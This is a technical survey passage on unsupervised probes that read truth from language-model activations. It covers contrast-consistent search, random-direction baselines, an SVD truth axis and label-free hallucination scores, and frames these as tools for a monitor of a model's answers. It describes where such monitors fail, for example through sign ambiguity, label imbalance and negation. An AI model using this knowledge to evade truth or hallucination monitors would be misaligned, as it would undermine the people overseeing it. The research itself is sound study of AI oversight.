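The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Much of CCS's average lead of 4 points over calibrated zero-shot comes from T5, where the lead is nearly 13 points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. However, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the sign of CCS, which can raise scores near 50 per cent, whereas zero-shot prompting needs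 no such choice.

A CCS direction fitted on one dataset usually worked on the others. CCS trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred much worse, with near-chance results. One likely reason for the difference is that CCS normalises the activations of each dataset separately, which removes any overall shift between datasets, and classifies pairs rather than single statements.

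Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models' outputs less reliable by beginning each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

Imitation of the earlier false answers may not explain why the model's output was wrong while its activations seemed to encode the right answer. Burns and colleagues found similar effects when the added answers were correct, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted the output for some other reason. Other methods were as robust as CCS. Logistic regression stayed at about 90 per cent, and the principal component lost only 2 points. Robustness depended more on which part of the model the activations came from. These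 results come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

### Choosing a direction without the CCS loss

CCS produces probabilities, but its decisions depend on something simpler, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds one half exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since σ always increases, this happens when θ·x⁺ + b is greater than θ·x⁻ + b. The b cancels, so CCS answers "Yes" when

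θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

Any direction θ gives an answer to a question through the sign of θ·u, where u is the difference x⁺ − x⁻ after normalisation. CCS is only one way to choose θ.

Another method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, the top principal component. If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, the truth part of u points one way for those and the opposite way for the rest. This spreads the differences out along the truth direction, while the subtraction cancels most of the content that the two halves of each pair share. Burns and colleagues call the method contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component, or CRC-TPC. It uses a standard calculation on the differences instead of a training loop.

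In the table, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1 per cent, 1.1 points below CCS. It was better than CCS on RoBERTa and slightly worse on the other four models in the average, but much worse on T0, which the average excludes. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters, averaged 70.2 per cent. On T0 it scored 79.0, slightly above CCS, so CRC-TPC's poor result there doesn't show that the CCS loss is necessary.

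Scott Emmons (2023) argues from these results in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance. He notes that standard unsupervised methods applied to the pairs perform about as well as CCS's new loss. He had often heard researchers explain CCS by its search for a logically consistent direction, but rarely by its pairs.

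Fry and colleagues found further support for this by comparing several ways of choosing θ on five datasets. They tested DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA separately. They averaged the scores for random directions over ten draws.

| Activations | Random direction | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 0.636 | 0.686 | 0.738 | 0.884 |
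| UnifiedQA, decoder | 0.629 | 0.831 | 0.753 | 0.914 |
| DeBERTa | 0.729 | 0.774 | 0.861 | 0.914 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.560 | 0.551 | 0.574 | 0.758 |
| Average accuracy | 0.639 | 0.711 | 0.731 | 0.867 |

The principal component is ahead of CCS by 2 points on average, but the gap varies widely between models. CCS leads by 8 points on UnifiedQA's decoder and trails by 9 on DeBERTa. The choice of loss can therefore matter for a particular model, even though neither method is better in general. The comparison has only four rows, so the 2-point average lead is weak evidence that the principal component is better.

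The two methods usually find quite different directions. The average cosine similarity between their directions is 0.17, compared with 0.78 between CCS runs from different random starts. Fry and colleagues explain this by considering both the midpoint of each pair and the difference between its halves. If both halves lie far from the probe's threshold on the same side, σ maps both to nearly 1 or both to nearly 0, and the loss is large. CCS therefore favours directions along which the differences are large but the midpoints are close to the threshold.

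They turn this into a loss of their own. Let σ_d² be the average of (θ·(x⁺ − x⁻))² and σ_m² the average of (θ·(x⁺ + x⁻))², with θ fixed at length one. They minimise

λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the differences count, and the solution is their top principal component, because normalisation gives them a mean of zero. Increasing λ puts more weight on keeping the midpoints near zero. With λ chosen to resemble CCS, the average cosine similarity with CCS directions was 0.63, so the explanation captures much of what CCS does. With λ chosen for accuracy, the method reached 0.756, but both choices used labels, and the second gives the method an advantage over its label-free rivals.

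Schouten and Bloem (2025) also replace the training of CCS with a direct calculation. They argue that a probe should optimise relative contrast consistency, and they reformulate CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of problem that PCA solves. The eigenproblem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random initialisation. Across a range of datasets, their methods perform about as well as CCS.

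### Why random directions score so well

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) tested randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and for each model included only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. The random probes averaged 75 per cent on some of these easy datasets, so a trained probe's score of 75 per cent on those datasets is no evidence that training improved it.

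These scores can't fall below 50 per cent because the choice of sign is free, but that doesn't explain why they rise so far above it. Activations might, for example, have three coordinates, one each for truth, the last word and the topic. The right answer is "Yes" to question A and "No" to question B.

| Question | "Yes" version | "No" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5, 10) | (−1, −5, 10) | (2, 10, 0) |
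| B | (−1, 5, −10) | (1, −5, −10) | (−2, 10, 0) |

The topic coordinate is the same in both halves of a pair, so it cancels in the difference. The last-word coordinate doesn't cancel, and it is larger than the truth coordinate. An arbitrary direction such as (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) gives a score of 7.2 for A and 6.8 for B, so the rule answers "Yes" to both.

Normalisation solves this. The mean of the "Yes" versions is (0, 5, 0) and the mean of the "No" versions is (0, −5, 0). After subtracting these means, the differences between the paired versions are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0). The same arbitrary direction now gives 0.2 and −0.2, so it classifies both questions correctly. Any direction with a nonzero first coordinate would work equally well, apart from the sign. If the rule were applied to the four normalised statements one at a time, with a threshold of zero, the topic would determine every answer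 and only two of the four would be right.

Real differences also contain variation that neither step removes. For question i, let s_i be 1 if "Yes" is right and −1 if "No" is right, and suppose that

u_i = s_i t + e_i

where t is a truth vector shared by all questions and e_i is everything else. A random direction in D dimensions picks up only about 1/√D of the length of t. But if e_i is spread evenly over all directions, the random direction also picks up only about 1/√D of its length. The two reductions cancel, so a random direction is no worse in 4,000 dimensions than in 400. If a is the length of t divided by the typical length of e_i, and everything follows a bell curve, the average accuracy with the better sign is

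1/2 + arctan(a)/π

An average of 75 per cent corresponds to a = 1, where truth accounts for half of the squared length of the differences. The average of 64 per cent that Fry and colleagues report corresponds to a = 0.47, where truth accounts for about 18 per cent of the squared length. These are rough estimates because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but they show how prominent truth can become after two steps that use no truth labels.

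Individual random directions vary widely around these averages. At a = 1, about one in twenty would score above 97 per cent, while others would score close to 50. A single random direction is therefore a poor baseline, so a comparison should use the average and spread over many.

In the comparison by Fry and colleagues, CCS scored 21 points above a coin flip but only 7 points above a random direction, so a random direction achieves about two thirds of that gain without any training. On GPT-Neo, CCS did slightly worse than the random directions.

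### What training still adds

Roger found that CCS did better than random directions on the datasets he tested. A single probe trained on all of a model's datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS finds something that the datasets share rather than an unrelated shortcut in each. He adds that this doesn't show that the shared property is what the model believes.

Roger and Collin Burns, who replied in the comments, disagree about how large the improvement is. Roger describes CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin". Burns points out that going from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the error rate to a fifth. He also expects random directions to do well mainly on easy datasets and on models such as UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions. Later averages from Fry and colleagues partly support this expectation, since random directions scored only 0.56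 on GPT-Neo. But CCS did no better on that model, so a weaker random direction doesn't mean that CCS adds more.

Roger's next experiment tested whether the direction CCS finds is special. He trained CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA with all datasets combined, the first direction reached 92 per cent accuracy and the second 91. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 directions. But when he removed the component of every activation along the difference of means, both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50 per cent.

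A two-dimensional example shows how both results can be true. In it, all true statements lie at (1,1) and all false ones at (−1,−1). The horizontal direction classifies every statement correctly. Removing it leaves the statements at (0,1) and (0,−1), which the vertical direction still separates. Removing the diagonal instead, which is the difference of means, puts all of them at (0,0).

A direction can therefore classify very well without containing all the information about truth. This makes CCS a poor tool for experiments that try to delete a model's representation of truth, and Roger notes that logistic regression has the same weakness. The 20 directions may not represent 20 different truth-like features. Burns suspects that they all divide the statements in nearly the same way, because many different boundaries can separate two well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space. Settling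 this would require comparing the directions' answers question by question, especially where they are wrong.

Burns also suggests sorting the statements into two groups by CCS's answers and taking the difference between the group means. This would be a centroid rule with CCS's answers in place of labels. It might recover a more complete direction if most of the answers are right and the errors don't correlate with some other feature.

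In a further experiment, Roger found that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on test data than a probe that always predicts 0.4, whose loss is 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.20. The trained probes' answers were still usually right, which raises doubts about whether good performance depends on logical consistency. For example, p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.90 give a loss of 0.79 + 0.81 = 1.60, because the probe gives both opposite answers a high probability. The CCS prediction is still "Yes" because p⁺ is larger, and that may well be correct.

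The outputs are also unreliable as probabilities. On yes-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, Fry and colleagues found that CCS gave much more confident outputs for UnifiedQA's encoder than for its decoder, but its accuracy was 0.523 on the encoder and 0.978 on the decoder. Someone without labels who chose the more confident probe would therefore have chosen the much less accurate one.

Where CCS reads the activations also matters. Roger added a short text such as "That's right!" after each answer. With activations from GPT-J's last layer, this made CCS much worse but had little effect on logistic regression. The added text hurt CCS less when the activations came from eight layers earlier. Roger's tentative explanation is that the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, which may have little to do with truth once other text follows the answer.

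### The hidden role of balanced answers

In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) point out that every training set in the original experiments contained each answer equally often. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the answers. They show that unbalanced training data can impair CCS and other methods that rely on contrast pairs.

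The normalisation step explains at least part of the problem. If "Yes" is right for 90 per cent of the questions, most of the "Yes" versions are true, so their mean contains some of the truth vector as well as the effect of the word. The average of s_i is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After normalisation, the truth part of the difference is (1 − 0.8)t = 0.2t when "Yes" is right and (−1 − 0.8)t = −1.8t when "No" is right.

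Suppose that t is twice the standard deviation of everything else along the chosen direction. When "Yes" and "No" answers are balanced, the rule is right about 98 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent of the correct answers are "Yes", it is right on 66 per cent of those questions and almost all of the others. Its overall accuracy is then 69 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for always answering "Yes".

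This also affects principal components and random directions, since they use the same normalised pairs. Principal components have the further problem that the variance due to truth shrinks to 36 per cent of its value in the balanced case, so another feature is more likely to become the top component. An experimenter can avoid some imbalance without knowing the answers, for instance by randomly choosing between "Is the Sun a star?" and "Is the Sun not a star?", although the word "not" may reverse the truth direction.

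The remaining choice of sign is, in principle, easier to make without labels. If a rule puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should make a false statement. Whichever group the rule puts the joined statement in should then be the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) uses this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The approach requires the direction to separate true from false for joined statements as well as simple ones.

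### CCS on TruthfulQA in 2026

Cho and colleagues included CCS in their 2026 comparison on TruthfulQA. The table also includes raw centroid scores from elsewhere in the same study. All scores are AUROCs on supplied answers.

| Model | P(True) | CCS | Raw centroid | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
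| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

On misconception questions, CCS is barely better than chance for GPT-2. For the two larger models, it does much better than P(True) and comes within 0.02 to 0.04 of the raw centroid rule, which uses labels. Cho and colleagues conclude that both CCS and methods that rely on a model's output fail on these questions, which is fair for GPT-2 but too harsh for the larger models. The trained probe is still clearly better than CCS. By the bell-curve formula, the Qwen2-7B scores correspond to a gap between true and false answers of 1.2 standard deviations for CCS and 2.2 for the trained probe.

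The weak GPT-2 scores fit a pattern in earlier work. CCS did poorly on GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, which all generate text from left to right and have had no instruction tuning. Left-to-right generation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B also generate text this way and scored better. Their larger size or their instruction tuning may account for the difference.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to CCS itself, because Cho and colleagues state only that they fitted it on contrast pairs without correctness labels. TruthfulQA has correct and incorrect answers rather than "Yes" and "No", so the usual normalisation doesn't carry over directly. Grouping the answers by correctness would need labels, and subtracting each group's mean would then remove the difference between the class centroids. Randomly assigning the answers in each pair to two groups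 would avoid both problems.

The comparison also lacks the two baselines from 2023, the top principal component of the differences and the average random direction. A CCS score of 0.85 shows that Mistral-7B's activations separate correct from incorrect answers, but without these baselines it does not show that the CCS loss helped find the separation.

### A recent extension to harmful statements

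Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One harmful statement is "Women are too emotional to lead", and its safe counterpart describes women as effective leaders. They make a "Yes" and a "No" version of each statement, which gives four activations per pair, and train an ordinary CCS probe on these activations.

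They then measure whether the probe treats the statements as opposites. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

The index is low when the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. For example, outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one give an index of 0.17. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, and so doesn't distinguish the statements, has an index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median index among layers with at least 75 per cent accuracy was 0.41, which isn't far below 0.5.

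Larger models separated the statements better. Accuracy reached 75 per cent in 28 per cent of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6 per cent of the layers of smaller ones. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching between two ways of writing the pairs changed it by 0.07. The probes therefore respond in some way to negation, not just to an extra token.

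This control doesn't replace a comparison with random directions. In parts of their analysis, Sadiekh and colleagues include layers where accuracy reaches 62.5 per cent, but random directions averaged 64 per cent in the 2023 comparison by Fry and colleagues. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the cut-off may admit layers where a trained direction is no more accurate than a random one.

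A more basic problem is that CCS does not determine which end of its direction means true. Sadiekh and colleagues distinguish "safe-aligned" models, in which the probe classifies the safe statements as true, from "harm-aligned" ones, in which it classifies the harmful statements as true. But reversing the direction can turn one pattern into the other with little or no increase in the CCS loss. A probe that classifies harmful statements as true is therefore evidence that the model believes them only if another test has already established which end of the direction means true.

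## A truth axis fitted without knowing which statement is true

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, uses contrast pairs made of statements instead of "Yes" and "No" answers to a question. Vicidomini pairs a true sentence with a false one that differs from it by one word, and looks for the direction along which the activations in such pairs differ most. The two sentences must have opposite truth values, but the calculation gives the same line whichever one is true. On well-known facts, the resulting rule scores almost as well as a trained probe. It does much worse on mixed material, and it can follow the wrong direction when some of the sentences contain "not".

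Vicidomini, an independent researcher, tested only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results come from one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini also uses the preprint to withdraw some earlier claims, including one that falsehood appears in the activations as a kind of rotation.

### From pairs of sentences to a direction

A typical pair is "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini calls these minimal pairs because only one content word changes. Adding "not" to the true sentence would also make it false, but it would change the number of tokens and introduce effects of how the model handles negation.

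Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the two sentences share, such as topic and template. These shared features usually vary much more than truth does. Poulis and colleagues found that a trained truth direction at layer 25 accounted for 0.5 to 17 per cent of the variance on five tasks. On four of them, a single direction at right angles to the truth direction accounted for at least 28 per cent.

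Write d_i for the difference between the two activations of pair i, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, each row has 1,536 numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises this matrix as D = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, ordered by how much of the total squared length of the differences lies along each. The first column, v₁, is the unit vector v that maximises

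Σ_i (d_i·v)²

Vicidomini uses v₁ as the truth axis and scores a new statement by its position along it, x·v₁. The method is close to CRC-TPC, the principal-component method for "Yes" and "No" pairs, but it does not subtract the average difference.

Because the sum uses squares, pairs whose activations lie far apart influence the axis more. To check whether a few such pairs determine the axis, Vicidomini rescaled every difference to the same length in four models. The new axes had cosines of at least 0.966 with the old ones, and AUROC rose by no more than 0.016.

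### Swapping the true and false sentences

Suppose someone mistakes the false sentence of a pair for the true one and subtracts in the wrong order. The row d_i becomes −d_i. To see why v₁ stays the same, rewrite the sum above as

Σ_i (d_i·v)² = vᵀ(DᵀD)v, where DᵀD = Σ_i d_i d_iᵀ

The axis depends on the pairs only through DᵀD, which is the sum of d_i d_iᵀ over all pairs. Reversing any number of pairs flips the sign of their d_i, but (−d_i)(−d_i)ᵀ = d_i d_iᵀ, so DᵀD and the line along v₁ stay the same.

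Two pairs in two dimensions are enough to check it. Let the differences, true minus false, be (3,1) and (1,3). Then

DᵀD = [9 3; 3 1] + [1 3; 3 9] = [10 6; 6 10]

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. The sum of squares is 16 along the diagonal (1,1)/√2 and only 4 along (1,−1)/√2, so the axis is the first diagonal. Reversing the second pair gives (−1,−3). Its contribution is still [1 3; 3 9], so the axis doesn't move.

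The difference of means does change. For paired data it is the average of the rows, which is (2,2) with the correct labels and (1,−1) after the reversal. These two vectors are perpendicular.

The result also depends on leaving the differences uncentred, whereas ordinary principal component analysis centres them first. With the correct labels, subtracting the average (2,2) leaves (1,−1) and (−1,1), so the top component would be the direction with no consistent truth signal. After the reversal, centring would give the other diagonal. CRC-TPC avoids this problem on balanced data because it averages over answers grouped by "Yes" and "No" rather than by truth.

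Writing the pairs, choosing the sign and the layer, and scoring the rule still require labels. For pairs written this way, the lemma saves little work, since anyone who can write the false sentence already knows the label. The lemma would be more useful when people know that two claims conflict but don't know which is right, as when two reference books give different birthplaces for the same person. Even then, both books could be wrong, and such a pair would add only noise.

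### A full stop after every sentence

Without a full stop, the example sentences would end in "star" and "planet", and a rule fitted on the difference between their last activations would partly detect the answer word. Vicidomini therefore ends every sentence with a full stop and reads the activation there.

Adding the full stop rotated the fitted axis by about 62 degrees (a cosine of 0.474). When Vicidomini refitted the axis without the full stop, it matched an older axis exactly, so no other change in the procedure caused the rotation. The angle doesn't show how much of the older axis came from the answer word, because adding a full stop also changes what the model is processing at the point of measurement.

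When every sentence ends in the same token, the AUROC at the starting embedding is 0.500 in all four models that Vicidomini checked. The design guarantees this result, because every sentence has the same starting vector at the full stop and so all the scores tie. The preprint nevertheless presents it as evidence that the axis does not read token identity. From the first layer onwards, attention can copy information about the answer word to the full stop.

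Testing on new answer words gives better protection against a direction that has only learned individual words, and Vicidomini reports that the answer words in the test pairs do not occur in the training pairs. The fitted direction could still detect how strongly the answer is associated with the subject, as "star" is with "Sun". In affirmative sentences, association and truth nearly always go together.

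### The gap to a trained probe

Vicidomini compared the axis with logistic regression on three sets of pairs, using layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and scoring statements one at a time. The first set contains well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. The second comes from CounterFact, and the third mixes CounterFact with TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the distances between the class means, calculated from the scores with the bell-curve formula.

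| Dataset | Pairs | Axis, AUROC | Trained probe, AUROC | Axis, standard deviations | Trained probe, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The axis trails by 0.051, 0.062 and 0.203. All three of its scores beat its permutation null, so a lucky choice of layer doesn't explain them. Vicidomini attributes the gaps to two effects. The first is that truth lies mostly along one direction for facts the model has learned, while the signal for other facts is weaker and spread over more directions. The second is that different kinds of fact have different truth directions, so a single axis fits a mixture badly.

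This table gives little support for the first effect. The gap grows by only 0.011 between the well-known facts and CounterFact, while Vicidomini estimates a sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUROC with 250 pairs. The order reverses when separation is measured in standard deviations, where the axis achieves about two thirds of the trained probe's separation on the well-known facts and about three quarters on CounterFact. On the mixture it achieves only about a third, so the second effect holds on both scales.

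But neither gap shows that truth needs more than one direction, because logistic regression also uses only one. Vicidomini writes that the trained probe can combine directions, but a weighted combination of directions is itself a direction. The probe's 0.841 on the mixture shows that one direction can work fairly well for both kinds of material. The gap measures how much worse v₁ performs than that direction.

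v₁ can fall short in at least two ways without truth becoming more complicated. The SVD gives more weight to large differences than to consistent ones. If truth adds 1 to every difference along one coordinate, while an unrelated feature adds 2 or −2 at random along another, the sum of squares is four times as large along the unrelated coordinate, so v₁ points along it. Averaging the labelled differences would cancel the unrelated feature and recover the truth direction. A model with less factual knowledge probably has a smaller truth component, which makes this failure more likely.

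The other problem is that subtraction removes topic and format only while the axis is being fitted, so they still affect the scores of single statements. Suppose true and false CounterFact statements score 1 and −1 along the axis, and true and false TruthfulQA statements score 4 and 2. Truth has the same direction and effect in both datasets, and the true statement in every pair scores higher. But the AUROC of the mixture is only 0.75, because a true CounterFact statement at 1 scores below a false TruthfulQA statement at 2. A trained probe can learn to cancel this shift. Reporting how often the true statement in each pair scores higher would show how much of the 0.203 gap comes from such shifts.

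TruthfulQA by itself may also account for much of the gap. The axis scored 0.656 when measured on TruthfulQA alone, hardly better than on the mixture, and Vicidomini gives no trained-probe score for comparison. Cho and colleagues found that the centroid rule reached 0.833 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-1.5B, a different model of similar size. The two studies prepare the data differently, but the contrast suggests that labels may help more than extra directions.

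In a direct test, adding a second direction barely changed the score. Vicidomini fitted a logistic regression to the positions along v₁ and a second direction at right angles to it. The score fell from 0.938 to 0.931 on the well-known facts and rose from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact and from 0.638 to 0.651 on the mixture. Most of what the trained probe uses on the mixture lies outside these two directions.

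### Measuring what a model knows

The claim about knowledge depends on the know-rate, the share of 200 CounterFact sentences that a model completes correctly. A fact counts as known if the completion begins with the right answer or contains it after a space. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 30 per cent of the facts counted as known (61 or 64 of the 200, depending on the version of the preprint).

This rule misses known facts when the model continues the sentence another way. It can also count a wrong completion as correct, such as "English, not French" when the answer is "French". The 45 well-known facts have no know-rate, only an informal check on a handful of prompts.

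Four models give a better comparison than the three datasets, because all of them use the same 250 CounterFact pairs.

| Model | Know-rate | Axis | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.5% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 0.785 | 0.897 | 0.112 |

In both families, the model with the higher know-rate has the smaller gap. Measuring separation in standard deviations gives the same result. The axis achieves 77 per cent of the probe's separation in the smaller Qwen model and 82 per cent in the larger, and 52 and 62 per cent in the corresponding Llama models. But these are only two comparisons, and in each the model with the higher know-rate is also the larger one. The relation fails between families, since Llama-3.2-1B has a higher know-rate than Qwen2.5-1.5B but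 more than twice the gap. Vicidomini limits the claim to models of the same family, partly because tokenizers and how models tend to complete text affect the know-rate.

The extended set of fourteen models weakens even this limited claim, because the results for Gemma, Granite and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models go against it. A more direct test would measure which facts each model knows, then fit and score the axis separately on known and unknown facts. Vicidomini acknowledges that filtering CounterFact in this way is necessary to make the claim quantitative.

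### Different axes for different kinds of fact

The fourteen models provide stronger evidence that truth directions vary with the kind of fact. Vicidomini sorted CounterFact into 33 categories, such as mother tongue, manufacturer and continent, and fitted a separate axis to 60 pairs from each. In each model, the cosines between these axes show which categories are close together and which are far apart. This pattern of cosines correlated positively between all 91 pairs of models, and the correlations averaged 0.798 after correcting for how well each model's own pattern repeats on new samples. Random error in the fitted axes would not produce such agreement.

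These comparisons leave out categories in which the axis scores 0.6 or less, on the grounds that the model does not know those facts. This treats separability as a measure of knowledge, but the two don't always match. OLMo-2-1B has a know-rate of 34 per cent but scores above 0.6 in only 13 categories, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has a know-rate of about 30 per cent and does so in 24.

Fitting one axis to several categories can go badly wrong. In a Qwen model, an axis fitted to eight categories together had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for continents, which points the opposite way from the axes for languages. Continents had the largest and most consistent differences, so they effectively determined the pooled axis. The sentences in this experiment had no full stop, so the answer words may have contributed to the result.

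Other studies also find several truth-related directions. When Bürger and colleagues removed their two truth directions from the activations, a new direction could still separate true from false city statements, but it did not work on other topics. In a February 2026 preprint proposing a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", Ying and colleagues report that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and that the specific ones are more effective for changing a model's behaviour. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, find sets of several directions that affect truth-related behaviour in more than one model family. These results don't rule out a single rule for varied facts, because a general direction may still classify well when specific ones exist. They do suggest fitting the rule to a balanced mix of many kinds of fact.

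### Adding negated pairs

All the pairs so far are affirmative. Vicidomini also built a set that mixes them with negated pairs, such as "The Sun is not a planet." and "The Sun is not a star." The algorithm received no labels marking which pairs contain "not". At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dominant direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, which Bürger and colleagues had found using labels. Its cosine with the general truth direction t_G was only 0.157.

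The two-direction model explains why. An affirmative pair has the difference 2(t_G + t_P), and a negated pair has 2(t_G − t_P). For n pairs of each kind, ignoring everything else in the activations,

DᵀD = 8n(t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ)

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, v₁ is the direction of the longer one. At the neighbouring layer 14, the truth directions fitted separately on affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, the squared length of t_P is (1 + 0.415)/(1 − 0.415), or about 2.4, times that of t_G, so the SVD should return t_P.

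This direction separates statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" lie at one end, and the two sentences about a planet lie at the other. The direction doesn't detect the word "not" itself, because both halves of a negated pair contain it and it largely cancels. A direction that tracked only the association between "Sun" and "star" would separate these sentences in the same way.

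Such an axis ranks negated statements backwards, so its overall AUROC on a balanced mixture is near 0.5 with either sign. The activations still contain information about whether negated statements are true, since t_G, fitted with labels, scored 0.954 on negated statements.

Vicidomini calls only this recovery of t_P "unsupervised", because the fitting uses no polarity labels. Polarity labels were needed to recognise the result as t_P, because the direction it was compared with came from statements sorted by both truth and negation.

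The order of the two directions varies between models. In LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the first principal component had a cosine of 0.98 with t_G, and the second a cosine of 0.97 with t_P. They first averaged the true and the false statements on each topic, but this alone should not change which of the two vectors is longer. They also used activations from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in a closely related model, so the order might well have been reversed at a slightly earlier layer. Someone applying the label-free axis to mixed sentences would need at least a few labelled negated examples to tell which of the two directions it was.

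## Scores that use neither labels nor pairs

CCS and Vicidomini's axis both require statements or answers arranged in opposite pairs. A monitor that reads a model's ordinary answers has only one activation per answer, so it needs a score that can be computed from a single activation. The simplest such scores barely beat chance on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. Researchers report AUROCs from about 0.7 to 0.94 for more elaborate methods on answers that models wrote themselves, but these methods may succeed partly by detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers.

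Most of this research is about detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model generates. The scores are based on the assumption that hallucinations have unusual activations, for example ones that are longer, more isolated or more spread out than those of correct answers.

### Simple scores on TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues tested five label-free scores on three models. In the table, x is the activation of an answer. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them.

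| Score | Computation | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation length | ‖x‖ | 0.508 | 0.608 | 0.621 |
| Reconstruction error | Difference between x and the autoencoder's copy of it | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the neighbours of x, divided by density around x | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| Cluster uncertainty | Distance from x to the nearest k-means centre | 0.523 | 0.557 | 0.534 |
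| Local dimension | Number of directions in which the activations near x vary | 0.547 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Best supervised rule | Uses labels | 0.757 | 0.881 | 0.890 |

The best label-free result, 0.621, corresponds to a gap of 0.44 standard deviations between correct and incorrect answers, compared with 1.7 for the supervised rule on the same model. Cho and colleagues do not state how they chose the signs of these scores. All fifteen results are above 0.5, which would be surprising for such weak scores if the signs were chosen independently of the labels.

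Local intrinsic dimension is the most developed of these ideas. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate it from the distances Q₁ to Q_T between x and its T nearest neighbours:

m(x) = [ (1/(T−1)) Σ_j log(Q_T/Q_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to T−1

In m dimensions, the number of points within distance t of a point x grows like t^m, so when m is high, most neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 4.7. Yin and colleagues expect untruthful answers to have higher estimates because they mix the patterns of the human-written prompt with those of the model's own text.

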